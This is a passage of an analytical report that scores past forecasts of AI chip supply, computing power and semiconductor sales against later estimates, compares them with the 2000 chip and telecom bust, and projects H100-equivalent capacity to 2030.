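In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that 100 million H100e would be available for one training run by the end of the decade, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Its researchers started from manufacturers' plans to expand packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the two limits on chip supply at the time, and allowed for more efficient chips. They then subtracted the chips that other AI companies would buy and those that would serve users.

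This forecast is for 2030, so nobody can score it yet. It also covers only the chips available to a single run, so it isn't comparable to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

If the company doing the training run has 20% of the world's computing power and uses all of it, the central figure requires a world total of 500 million H100e, or growth of 1.9-fold a year from the end of 2025. The low end of the range requires 1.4-fold growth and the high end 2.5-fold. The total tripled in 2025, so growth could slow considerably and still produce a result within the range, partly because the range is so wide.

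### The AI 2027 calculation

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of how AI might develop over the following three years. Its hardware numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) and determine how many copies of an AI system the scenario's leading company can run. Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e at the end of 2027.

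Dean multiplied two growth rates. One was the growth in chip efficiency, meaning computing power per unit of chip area, which had historically been 1.35-fold a year. Dean checked this rate against Nvidia's plans. A Rubin GPU was expected to have about six times the computing power of an H100 and 2.4 times the area, so efficiency would improve 2.5-fold over three years, which matches the historical rate.

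The other rate was for the total area of AI chips produced. Dean thought TSMC had plenty of wafer capacity, so packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production. Both had reportedly expanded 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC and SK hynix were projecting only about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expected both to double each year instead, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gives about 1.65. Multiplying that by 1.35 gives 2.23, which Dean rounded to 2.25.

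The table compares Dean's yearly figures with Epoch AI's later estimates, all in millions of H100e. Dean's figures for 2023 and 2024 were estimates for past years, and only the 2025 figure was a forecast.

| Year | Produced, Dean | Stock at year-end, Dean | Sold, Epoch AI | Total sold by year-end, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | 13 | 20 |

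### Do Dean and Epoch AI count the same thing?

Dean and Epoch AI define an H100e differently. Dean used Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI compares only 8-bit operations. The two methods give the same result for most of the important chips, because a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers scores the same either way. Under both methods, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

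Dean also left out weak chips, roughly those with less than a quarter of an H100's computing power. This excludes Nvidia's H20, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium, all of which Epoch AI counts. Removing them lowers Epoch AI's total from 6.9 million to about 6.1 million for the end of 2024, and from 20 million to about 19 million for the end of 2025. That makes Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 slightly closer, but it raises actual growth during 2025 from 2.9-fold to 3.2-fold, further from the 2.1-fold in Dean's table.

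### Why the level looks better than the growth rate

Dean's forecast of the stock at the end of 2025 was close, with a delivery ratio of 1.1, but partly because two errors offset each other. By Epoch AI's count, the stock at the end of 2024 was 6.9 million, only 81% of what Dean assumed, and its growth factor over the next year was 1.38 times the one Dean forecast (0.81 × 1.38 = 1.12). If Dean had started from 6.9 million and kept the same growth rate, the forecast would have been 14.6 million and the delivery ratio about 1.4.

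The starting stock was too high because Dean overestimated the older chips. Dean's estimate of 2024 production was close. So was the estimate of Nvidia's 2023 shipments, at 1.2 million H100e compared with Epoch AI's 1.1 million. But Dean added 800,000 H100e for other companies' chips that year, mostly Google's TPUs, while Epoch AI counts only about 200,000 H100e of TPUs.

Dean's figures also imply that 2 million H100e already existed before 2023. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022, so they leave out some older chips, but these can't account for the difference. Nvidia sold around 700,000 A100s in 2022, each worth about a third of an H100. It would have had to sell more than 5 million of them before 2022 to make up the difference.

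Dean had compared the starting figures with the best evidence then available, including Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of how much computing power Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta owned. Those estimates totaled between 1.1 million and 4 million H100e at the start of 2024. The middle of that range is well above what Epoch AI now estimates for the whole world at that time.

Dean had counted about 2.4 million H100e too many from before 2024 and forecast about 2 million too few for 2025, so the two errors nearly canceled by the end of 2025. The overcount matters less over time because old chips make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing total, but the error in growth compounds.

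The forecast also covered only nine months. Dean put the stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025, and Epoch AI's quarterly estimates give about 9.6 million for the end of that month. Dean therefore forecast that companies would add 8 million H100e over the next nine months, and they sold between 10 and 11 million. The delivery ratio for that period is 1.3.

The actual growth rate depends on what one measures. Dean's 2.25-fold was close to the long-run trend Epoch AI had found, in which the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend of 3.3-fold a year to quarterly sales since 2022. In October 2026 it revised this, finding that new computing power sold each quarter had grown roughly 6-fold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

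Sales grew 2.5-fold, only slightly more than the 2.2-fold growth in production that Dean forecast for 2025. The total grew faster than sales because the stock from earlier years was so small. The total would now have to grow about 2.2-fold a year to reach the 100 million that Dean forecast for the end of 2027.

### Chips sold or chips running?

Dean calculated total computing power from chip production, so chips sold are the fairer comparison. But the supplement also calls this computing power "available" and converts it into a data-center power requirement, as if all the chips were running. Between 12 and 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation took, so Dean's forecast was 10% to 50% too high by that measure.

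The choice has little effect on growth. With a delay of one quarter, the number of chips running rose from about 5 million at the end of 2024 to 16 million a year later. With a delay of two quarters, it rose from 3.6 million to 12 million. Both numbers grew a little over threefold, so Dean's growth rate was too low whichever chips one counts.

### Forecasts for single companies

Dean's forecasts for individual companies had larger errors than the forecast of the total. Adding the gains Dean projected for 2025 to each company's estimated holdings at the end of 2024 gives 4 million H100e for Google, 2.7 million for Meta and 1.5 million for xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million and Meta 2.3 million, counting chips sold, while xAI was using 600,000 to 700,000. Dean based the xAI forecast on the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers.

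As with the world total, Dean's starting estimate for OpenAI was too high and the expected growth rate too low, so the result for the end of 2025 was nearly right. Dean estimated that OpenAI was using 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, which implies 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later.

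All the delivered figures in this table are Epoch AI estimates. Where forecasters gave no figure for the target date, the forecast amount is calculated from the trend they stated.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Amount forecast, H100e | Amount delivered, H100e | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World shipments, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2024 | 5–10 million | 5.3 million | 0.5–1.1 |
| World shipments, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2025 | 10–20 million | 13 million | 0.7–1.3 |
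| Largest cluster, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Dec 2025 | 480,000 | 470,000, largest site | 1.0 |
| World production, Dean | Apr 2025 | 2025 | 11 million | 13 million | 1.2 |
| World stock, Dean | Apr 2025 | End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold | 1.1 |
| World stock, Dean | Apr 2025 | End of 2025 | 18 million | 12–16 million running | 0.7–0.9 |
| OpenAI, Dean | Apr 2025 | End of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million | 1.1 |
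| xAI, Dean | Apr 2025 | End of 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 0.4–0.5 |

### The AI Futures Project's own grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* by comparing the actual pace of progress on each quantity with the predicted pace. It found that computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace because measures such as coding ability and the speedup of AI research had fallen behind.

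Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, so they strongly affect the average. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but the group preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. The group considers computing power less informative than direct measures of what AI systems can do.

"On pace" fairly describes the level of computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the total passed 18 million H100e around mid-November 2025, about six weeks before the date in Dean's forecast. The label is less accurate for growth, since the total nearly tripled in a year when Dean expected it to slightly more than double.

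## Did forecasters err in one direction, and why?

Several analysts think forecasters have habitually been too cautious about AI hardware. Bajarin ended a review of forecasts from 2023 and 2024 by wondering whether the industry is still "not bullish enough". Cortex Advisory, a chip research firm, checked seven predictions from late 2025 in *Grading 7 Semiconductor Predictions 6 Months Later* and concluded that the industry's mistakes were all on the cautious side. But it judged five of the predictions correct and one still open, so that conclusion rests mainly on a single miss.

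### Sorting the errors

The table below sorts 41 of the forecasts scored above, all made since 2023. A forecast counts as too low if the whole range of estimates for its delivery ratio was above 1.1, and too high if the whole range was below 0.9.

| Forecasts | Too low | Close or unclear | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| Made in 2023 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Made in 2024 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
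| Made in 2025 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Less than a year ahead | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| A year or more ahead | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Dollars | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chips, servers and racks | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Packaging capacity | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Data-center power and electricity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Computing power | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Underestimates were more common than overestimates, but most of the underestimates date from 2023. Forecasters in 2024 erred about as often in each direction. Some 2023 forecasts that aren't in the table were exceptions, such as JPMorgan's forecast of more than 4 million H100s for 2024.

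Forecasts made in 2023 are also the main reason longer-range forecasts look more biased than shorter-range ones. Of the forecasts made in 2024 for at least a year ahead, four were too low and three were too high.

Few of the forecasts from 2023 reached beyond 2024, and those that did were far too low. The June 2023 model of the AI chip market implied 2025 spending of at most half what companies actually spent. In August 2023, an unnamed forecaster cited by Bajarin expected industry-wide CoWoS capacity of 25,000 to 30,000 wafers per month in 2025, but TSMC alone probably had more than twice that.

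The forecasts that were too high were mostly for one product or one company's plans, such as the GB200 racks or xAI's chip purchases. Developers' opening dates were also too early, and utilities' lists of connection requests overstated what would be built, though neither is in the table. The packaging targets from late 2024 are weaker evidence of overestimation, because the figure for the end of 2025 that they are compared with is itself a projection.

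Suppliers' own forecasts were wrong in both directions. TSMC and SK hynix had more orders than they could fill, and they predicted growth rates well below what followed. Intel's sales target for Gaudi and Nvidia's schedule for its racks were too optimistic.

The 41 forecasts aren't a random sample, because journalists repeat striking numbers and people remember the forecasts that failed. The table is therefore better evidence of how the errors changed over time than of how often forecasters are wrong.

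### The Creative Strategies review

Bajarin's review, which Creative Strategies published in July 2026, covers more of the supply chain than most such reviews. It compares old forecasts by Creative Strategies and other firms with newer figures for accelerators, packaging, memory, networking, power, capital spending and business software. Bajarin distinguishes outcomes from revised models and from "run rates", such as one quarter's sales, and says that only an outcome can prove an old forecast wrong.

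That rule is sound, but none of the seven comparisons at the top of the article follows it. Five compare an old forecast with a newer one, usually Creative Strategies' own. The figure of 5.8 times for the accelerator market, for example, is the firm's current forecast for 2027 divided by the old one. The other two use actual figures but compare unlike things. One compares Nvidia's revenue for a single quarter, including systems and networking, with a forecast of chip sales. The other compares the most powerful new racks, at 120 to 142 kilowatts, with a forecast that the average rack would reach 40 kilowatts by 2030.

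Bajarin checks some of the forecasts in the review against outcomes. Memory sales in 2024 were 27% above forecast, and total chip sales came within about 11% of forecast in both 2024 and 2025. These errors are much smaller than the multiples at the top of the article, which run as high as 5.8.

Creative Strategies' own forecasts have also changed too fast to be used to judge others. Bajarin lists a 2022 forecast of a $1 trillion chip market in 2030 among those that proved too low. But his firm later predicted "more than $1 trillion by decade's end", according to eeNews Europe's *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom*. By July 2026, its forecast for 2030 was $3.49 trillion. Sales will pass $1 trillion this year, but a bust could still bring them back near that level in 2030, so it is too early to judge either forecast.

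Bajarin doesn't name the outside forecasters, so most of the old numbers are hard to check. An exception is the late-2023 forecast of about $130 billion for memory, which matches the figure that World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS 2023) published that November. WSTS is an organization of chip companies that compiles the industry's sales.

The choice of examples also affects the result. In the same month as the unnamed packaging forecast, JPMorgan predicted that TSMC alone would reach about the same capacity a year sooner than that forecast did. If Bajarin had used JPMorgan's forecast, packaging would not have looked like such a clear miss.

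Bajarin's main explanation is that forecasters defined the market too narrowly. They counted the large models that developers would probably train, then the accelerators needed to train them. They left out most of the demand from running those models for users, and treated memory, networking and racks as minor inputs. Some evidence supports this explanation. Within 11 months, forecasters raised one forecast of 2027 sales of AI network switches from $8.5 billion to $15.2 billion.

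But a narrow boundary can't directly explain errors in quantities whose definitions stayed the same. Forecasters underestimated both H100 shipments, which include only H100s, and the WSTS memory figure, which includes memory chips whether or not they go beside an accelerator. The explanation works better as a claim about demand, since someone who ignored inference would expect customers to buy fewer H100s.

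Some of the gaps in the review exist because Bajarin compares figures for different categories, such as $15.2 billion for switches and $105 billion for all networking chips. Bajarin acknowledges that these categories differ.

Bajarin also admits to underestimating prices. Creative Strategies now expects chip companies to ship 25% to 30% more chips in 2028 than in 2025, while the average price rises from about $0.75 to more than $2.10, so revenue would grow by about 260%. If that is right, most of the revenue that earlier analysts failed to predict will come from higher prices rather than extra supply.

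### Accurate totals with inaccurate parts

A January 2024 model in Bajarin's review forecast worldwide chip sales of $645 billion in 2024 and $718 billion in 2025. Actual sales were $630.5 billion and $795.6 billion, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) and its earlier releases. The model was 2% too high for 2024, and sales exceeded its 2025 forecast by 11%. Gartner (2024), a market-research firm, forecast a nearly identical $717 billion for 2025.

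An error of 2% means little, because market researchers disagree by more than that about past sales. Gartner (2026) puts 2025 chip sales excluding memory at $589 billion, while WSTS's figures give $566 billion.

Bajarin gives no breakdown of the January 2024 model, but WSTS published one for its own forecast two months earlier. The table compares that breakdown with the results in WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025). Logic includes GPUs, and discrete chips are single components such as power transistors.

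| Type of chip | Forecast for 2024, in billions | Sales in 2024, in billions | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $129.8 | $165.5 | 1.28 |
| Logic | $191.7 | $215.8 | 1.13 |
| Microprocessors and microcontrollers | $81.9 | $78.6 | 0.96 |
| Analog | $84.1 | $79.6 | 0.95 |
| Optoelectronics | $43.3 | $41.1 | 0.95 |
| Sensors | $20.1 | $18.9 | 0.94 |
| Discrete | $37.5 | $31.0 | 0.83 |
| Total | $588.4 | $630.5 | 1.07 |

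WSTS underestimated memory and logic by $60 billion and overestimated everything else by $18 billion. Hutcheson described the same split in *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2025*. Forecasters underestimated 2024 as a whole but expected too much from phones, cars and PCs with AI features. The total alone doesn't show how much of the industry's growth was going into AI data centers.

In 2025 there was less to offset the errors. In December 2024, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Poised for Strong Growth in 2024 and 2025* (2024) forecast that logic sales would grow 17% in 2025 and memory sales 13%. Both grew 39%, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), and total sales were 14% above forecast.

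The forecasts for 2026 were worse still. In spring 2025, WSTS (2025) expected 2026 sales of $760.7 billion, less than the industry went on to sell in 2025. By December 2025 it had raised its forecast to $975 billion. It now expects $1.803 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). That total won't change much, since only a month of the year is left.

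Memory accounts for almost 90% of the increase in WSTS's 2026 sales forecast since December 2025. WSTS then expected memory sales of $295 billion and now expects $1.02 trillion, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). The new forecast is about 4.4 times 2025 memory sales, yet Micron expected the industry to ship only about 20% more bits. The largest error in revenue forecasts during the boom therefore came mainly from underestimating prices.

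### Possible causes

Analysts often base their forecasts on what companies announce, and companies have reasons to promise less than they expect to deliver. Forecasts of capital spending by the largest cloud companies fit this pattern. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street's consensus implied growth of about 20% that year, but spending grew more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Quarterly results in late 2025 raised the consensus for 2026 from $465 billion to $527 billion. It has since reached about $800 billion, according to Goldman Sachs, although this is still a forecast.

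Suppliers may also have been surprised. WSTS, whose members are chip companies, describes its forecast as a consensus. If those companies had privately expected logic and memory to grow by 39% in 2025, they would have had to keep that expectation out of the WSTS forecast as well as hide it from investors.

Many forecasters also expected the usual chip cycle, in which shortages lead to overbuilding and then to falling prices. That was a reasonable starting point. By Hutcheson's account, annual growth in chip sales since 1995 has averaged 6%, with a median near zero and a range of 70 percentage points. Malcolm Penn of the research firm Future Horizons said of 2024, "The AI growth we under-called" (eeNews Europe's *Future Horizons lifts 2025 forecast for a fragile chip market*). He had also not expected prices to stay strong all year. In January 2026 he called a correction inevitable, though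 he didn't know when it would come, and forecast 12% growth for the year (DQIndia's *Global semiconductor industry could grow 12% (18%) in 2026*), compared with the 127% that WSTS now expects.

But predictions from forecasters who expected the boom to continue were also far too low. Manners (2026), in *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year*, listed forecasts of semiconductor growth in 2026. The lowest, 9.5%, came from a model based on past revenue trends, and the highest was 30%. Fear of a downturn can explain the lowest of these, but not the forecasts of 26% and 30%.

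Unexpected demand best explains the errors in packaging forecasts, because TSMC later added capacity it had not yet decided to build in mid-2023. Memory makers couldn't expand output as quickly, so the extra demand raised prices instead. If unexpected demand were the main cause of forecast errors, forecasts that looked a few months ahead would show little bias, and longer ones would be too low until forecasters caught up with demand. The 41 forecasts roughly fit that pattern.

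Some errors came from poor information about the present rather than from surprise demand. In August 2023 the Financial Times' sources underestimated how many H100s Nvidia would ship in the next four months, and BloombergNEF seems to have miscounted data centers that were already running.

Duplicate orders push forecasts up, so they can't explain the underestimates of 2023. They help explain utilities' high forecasts, as the drop in requests to AEP Ohio suggests. They can also inflate the sales figures that forecasters start from, if customers receive and store more chips than they need.

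The evidence that commercial incentives biased forecasts is weaker. Utilities earn a return on what they build, and Creative Strategies sells the kind of research its article promotes. But forecasters with similar incentives have erred in opposite directions. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group for US chip companies, badly overestimated sales in 2000, while WSTS, which also consists of chip companies, has underestimated them since 2023. A better test would compare forecasts of the same quantities over the same dates from forecasters with and without a stake in the result.

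### One boom, many forecasts

The fifteen underestimates are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent errors would be, because most of them share a cause. Nine are from 2023, when forecasters failed to foresee the same jump in demand for AI chips. Of those nine, two come from the same Financial Times reporting and two from the same DIGITIMES report. Four of the nine are about CoWoS.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecast errors vary by the same amount and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

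n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the 12 forecasts from 2023 would be worth fewer than two independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only about two. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but forecasts for the whole chip market suggest that it is high. Manners reported that the best public forecast of growth in 2025 was 15%, and that several others were between 12% and 14%. Sales grew by about 26%. The leading forecasters were within three percentage points of one another and more than ten from the result, so their agreement was a poor guide to how wrong they might be.

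### The boom of 2000

During an earlier boom, the SIA forecast in November 2000 that chip sales would grow 37% that year, to $205 billion, and approach $320 billion within three years (VanPelt, *SIA Calls for Major Semiconductor Growth*, 2000). Its forecast for 2001 was $249 billion, according to DQWeek's *SIA forecasts boom in chip market in 2001*. In June 2000 it had expected growth of only 31% that year, so an observer in November could have concluded that the forecasters were being too cautious.

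Global chip sales in 2001 were $138.9 billion, according to Vision Systems Design's *Global chip sales up 1.3% in recovery year* (2003). That was 56% of the SIA's forecast, so anyone who had raised the forecast to correct for the SIA's past caution would have been even further off.

The research firm Dataquest made the same mistake. In October 2000 it expected growth in chip sales to moderate over the next two years, with a slight downturn in 2003 (ABC News' *Demand for Chips Strong* (2000)). Instead, sales fell 33% in 2001, two years earlier than forecast, to $152 billion by Dataquest's own preliminary count (Vision Systems Design's *Preliminary statistics show 2001 as worst year for semiconductor industry* (2001)).

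Excess inventory was part of the reason. By early 2001 the SIA no longer expected to meet its forecast because customers had so many unused chips, according to Semiconductor Digest's *2000 was a banner year for the semiconductor industry, SIA reports*. That November the SIA also blamed weak demand for equipment and cut its 2003 forecast to $181 billion, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA forecasts chip market to total $218 billion in 2004* (2001). Chip companies quickly stopped expanding. Sales of chip-making equipment fell 41% in 2001, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2002).

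Much of the demand in 2000 came from telecommunications, where forecasts were also "highly inaccurate" (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003, *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*). Executives and officials repeatedly claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that it had done so only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and had roughly doubled every year since. Companies that believed the faster rate laid far more fiber than they needed.

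The same kind of mistake is possible with AI chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and then about 2.5-fold a year. Someone who applied the 2023 rate to that year's sales of 1.3 million H100 equivalents would have forecast sales of 47 million for 2025, but the industry sold 13 million.

The telecom boom also shows that forecasters can underestimate supply just before a glut. Odlyzko found that traffic on the link between a Swiss academic network and the United States grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year, or about five times as much over the whole period. A forecast of capacity based on traffic would have been much too low, even though the link ended up with far more capacity than it needed. One link can't represent the whole industry, but it shows why TSMC building more capacity than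 forecasters expect doesn't prove that customers will use all of that capacity.

It is hard to judge how close AI is to such a turn. S&P Global (2026) describes investment booms as moving through four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. It sees the main risk in companies borrowing to invest before they know that the returns will cover the cost. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs calculated that the largest AI companies would need to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecom peak of the late 1990s as a share of the economy. The latest consensus is $800 billion.

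In July 2026, Penn was still arguing that the boom would not last (van Gerven, 2026, *Today’s chip boom won’t last*). But packaging and memory remain scarce, and Cortex Advisory reports that memory companies have signed fixed-price contracts lasting three to five years, which could soften a fall in sales. A shortage alone is weak evidence that demand will hold up. In November 2000 the SIA's president called demand for internet and telecom chips "robust", and by early 2001 the SIA had abandoned its forecast.

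## How much error should be expected in projections of inference capacity for 2030?

Inference capacity is how much work the world's chips can do when running trained models. Analysts often measure it in output tokens per second, where a token is a short piece of text. A projection for 2030 made now covers four years, longer than almost any forecast that can already be checked. An error of about 2.5 times in either direction would be unsurprising for the total computing power of AI chips. For inference capacity, an unsurprising error would be closer to four times, even if forecasters agreed in advance which model the chips would run.

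### The main projections

BloombergNEF's 2026 base case, which covers projects it considers likely to go ahead, projects that US data centers will need 118 gigawatts in 2030, according to Utility Dive. That is 52% higher than its December 2025 outlook, which implies an earlier figure of about 78 gigawatts. A second BloombergNEF projection, based on expected deliveries of AI chips, is 42 gigawatts higher than the base case, at about 160. S&P expects more than 180. Forecasters' estimates for 2030 span about 100 gigawatts, twice the capacity US data centers had at the end of 2025.

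BloombergNEF raised its base case partly because projects have become larger. It added about 100 gigawatts to its list of US projects in a year, and the list now includes more than 70 projects of at least a gigawatt each. Developers never build many of the sites they announce, so the longer list is only moderate evidence that more capacity will open by 2030.

The IEA projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, and Gartner projects 1,200. Both figures include ordinary computing as well as AI.

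Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends recent trends instead of counting projects. It projects that the installed computing power of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, while AI's energy use grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 1.2% of world electricity demand. Elsewhere, the report puts AI data centers' share of that demand at 2% or more. The trends could break if investors lost confidence, governments regulated AI tightly, or chips or energy ran short. They could also speed up if AI automated much of AI research.

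### Five years of doubling or tripling

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If that total doubles every year, it will reach 640 million by the end of 2030. If it triples every year, it will reach 4.9 billion, which is 7.6 times as many. If it grows 2.3-fold every year, the rate given in *AI in 2030*, it will reach 1.3 billion.

Retirements hardly change these totals. Even if owners scrapped every chip sold before 2026, the total on the doubling path would fall by only 3%. Installation delays matter more. If chips enter service two quarters after they are sold, about 450 million of the 640 million would be running.

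One of the five years is nearly over. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, the total will be about 52 million at the end of this year. Annual doubling from there would give 840 million in 2030 and annual tripling 4.3 billion, which narrows the gap between the two projections from a factor of 7.6 to a factor of 5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs that growth is slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

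### What spending, power and factories could support

The table below gives rough estimates of what each path would require in 2030. The paths differ so much that these are enough to distinguish them.

Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and that the largest cloud companies' spending has been growing about 70% a year. That implies AI capital spending of roughly $590 billion in 2025. The lower cost in each range assumes that a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, as Dean does in the AI 2027 supplement. The higher cost uses Epoch AI's figure of 30%.

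Dean estimates 0.75 kilowatts of power per H100e in 2025, including the rest of the data center. The higher power figures assume that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.24 a year, as in Dean's projections for 2023 to 2027. The lower ones use 1.44, the rate implied by *AI in 2030*.

AI chips accounted for about 12% of the advanced logic dies that factories made worldwide in 2025. The last column assumes, following Dean, that computing power per unit of chip area rises 1.35-fold a year and that factories expand by 15% a year.

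| Yearly growth | Total sold by end of 2030 | AI spending in 2030 | Power for AI, worldwide | Share of advanced logic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 640 million H100e | $2.7–3.9 trillion | 80–160 GW | About a third |
| 2.3-fold | 1.3 billion H100e | $6–9 trillion | 160–330 GW | About three-quarters |
| 3-fold | 4.9 billion H100e | $27–39 trillion | 600–1,250 GW | More than three times the total |

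Tripling fails every one of these tests. The spending would be roughly a quarter to a third of today's world economic output. The figure would come down to $4 trillion only if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year. Growth of 2.3-fold a year is physically possible, but chipmakers would have to divert much of the advanced-chip supply that now goes to phones and ordinary computers, or factories would have to expand faster than Dean assumes.

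The doubling path is consistent with forecasts of US data-center power. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At that share, the doubling path would require 60 to 120 gigawatts for AI in the United States. US data centers had 47 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. AI chips probably needed 11 to 14 gigawatts of that, which leaves about 35 for ordinary computing. If ordinary computing stopped growing, the total would be 95 to 155 gigawatts, close to the range between BloombergNEF's two projections.

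The power may still arrive late. Utility Dive reports that Bank of America expects the United States to need more than 230 gigawatts of new generating capacity over five years, while regulated utilities plan to add about 93. Developers would have to get much of the rest from independent power companies or generate it themselves.

Doubling is not guaranteed either, because it requires spending to roughly triple or quadruple from its 2026 level. If spending stays at $1 trillion a year, the total will reach 280 to 360 million H100e by the end of 2030, because chips will keep getting cheaper. If spending halves in 2027 and never recovers, the total will still reach about 165 to 205 million, eight to ten times the level at the end of 2025.

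### Should forecasters raise their projections?

Forecasts made in 2023 were mostly too low, but the limits above make it risky to scale up today's forecasts mechanically. Growth in 2025 was 1.38 times what Dean forecast. Multiplying the growth rate in *AI in 2030* by the same factor gives 3.2-fold growth a year and 6.4 billion H100e in 2030, even more than the tripling path. Some forecasters have also already corrected their forecasts, so adding another 50% to BloombergNEF's new base case may correct for the same error twice.

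Not every past projection was too low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4, in line with an earlier Epoch AI projection.

Demand is the better argument for fast growth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Google's token counts and an outside estimate of all providers' tokens have both grown about tenfold a year, and estimates that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows only 3.4-fold. Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens come from small, cheap models. But customers are also paying more. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's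 threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

But these two companies' growth is a poor guide to the world's, because they can also grow by taking a larger share of the total. Together they used about 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years, and after that they could hardly grow faster than the industry.

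The first argument for slower growth is financial. AI spending already takes most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. To spend much more, they need to increase AI revenue quickly or borrow. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system. A company that builds from profits can keep building through a disappointing year, but one that depends on debt may have to stop if lenders lose confidence. Debt therefore lets companies build faster at first but makes a sudden drop in spending more likely.

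Epoch AI argues that lead times also limit growth, with each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adding about a year. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, a major factory upgrade about two, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for one ten times as large. Simply extrapolating OpenAI's growth would give it a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, reducing growth from about 2.3-fold a year to 1.5-fold.

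This slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, and investors have paid for new data centers before seeing the returns from the last ones. Companies can also overlap some steps, for example by applying for permits before they have the money. The limit on factories is harder to avoid, because a factory that a chip company commits to now would open around 2031. Nearly all the wafers for 2030 must therefore come from factories that already exist or are under construction. Dean expects wafer supply to become the main limit after 2027 and to slow growth in chip output from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Extending Dean's figures, with continued gains in chip efficiency, gives about 660 million H100e at the end of 2030, almost exactly the number on the doubling path.

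A reasonable range for the end of 2030 is therefore 200 million to 1.3 billion H100e. The low end corresponds to a sharp fall in spending and the high end to the trend in *AI in 2030*. Each end differs from the middle estimate of about 500 million by a factor of about 2.5, which is also what an error in yearly growth of a factor of 1.25 would compound to over four years. The June 2023 model of the AI chip market was off by a factor of 1.4 a year, which would compound to 3.8, but limits on factories and power make such a large underestimate less likely this time.

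### From chips to tokens

A forecast of H100e is still not a forecast of inference capacity. The conversion is

tokens per second = chips running × share used for inference × tokens per second from a fully loaded chip × average load

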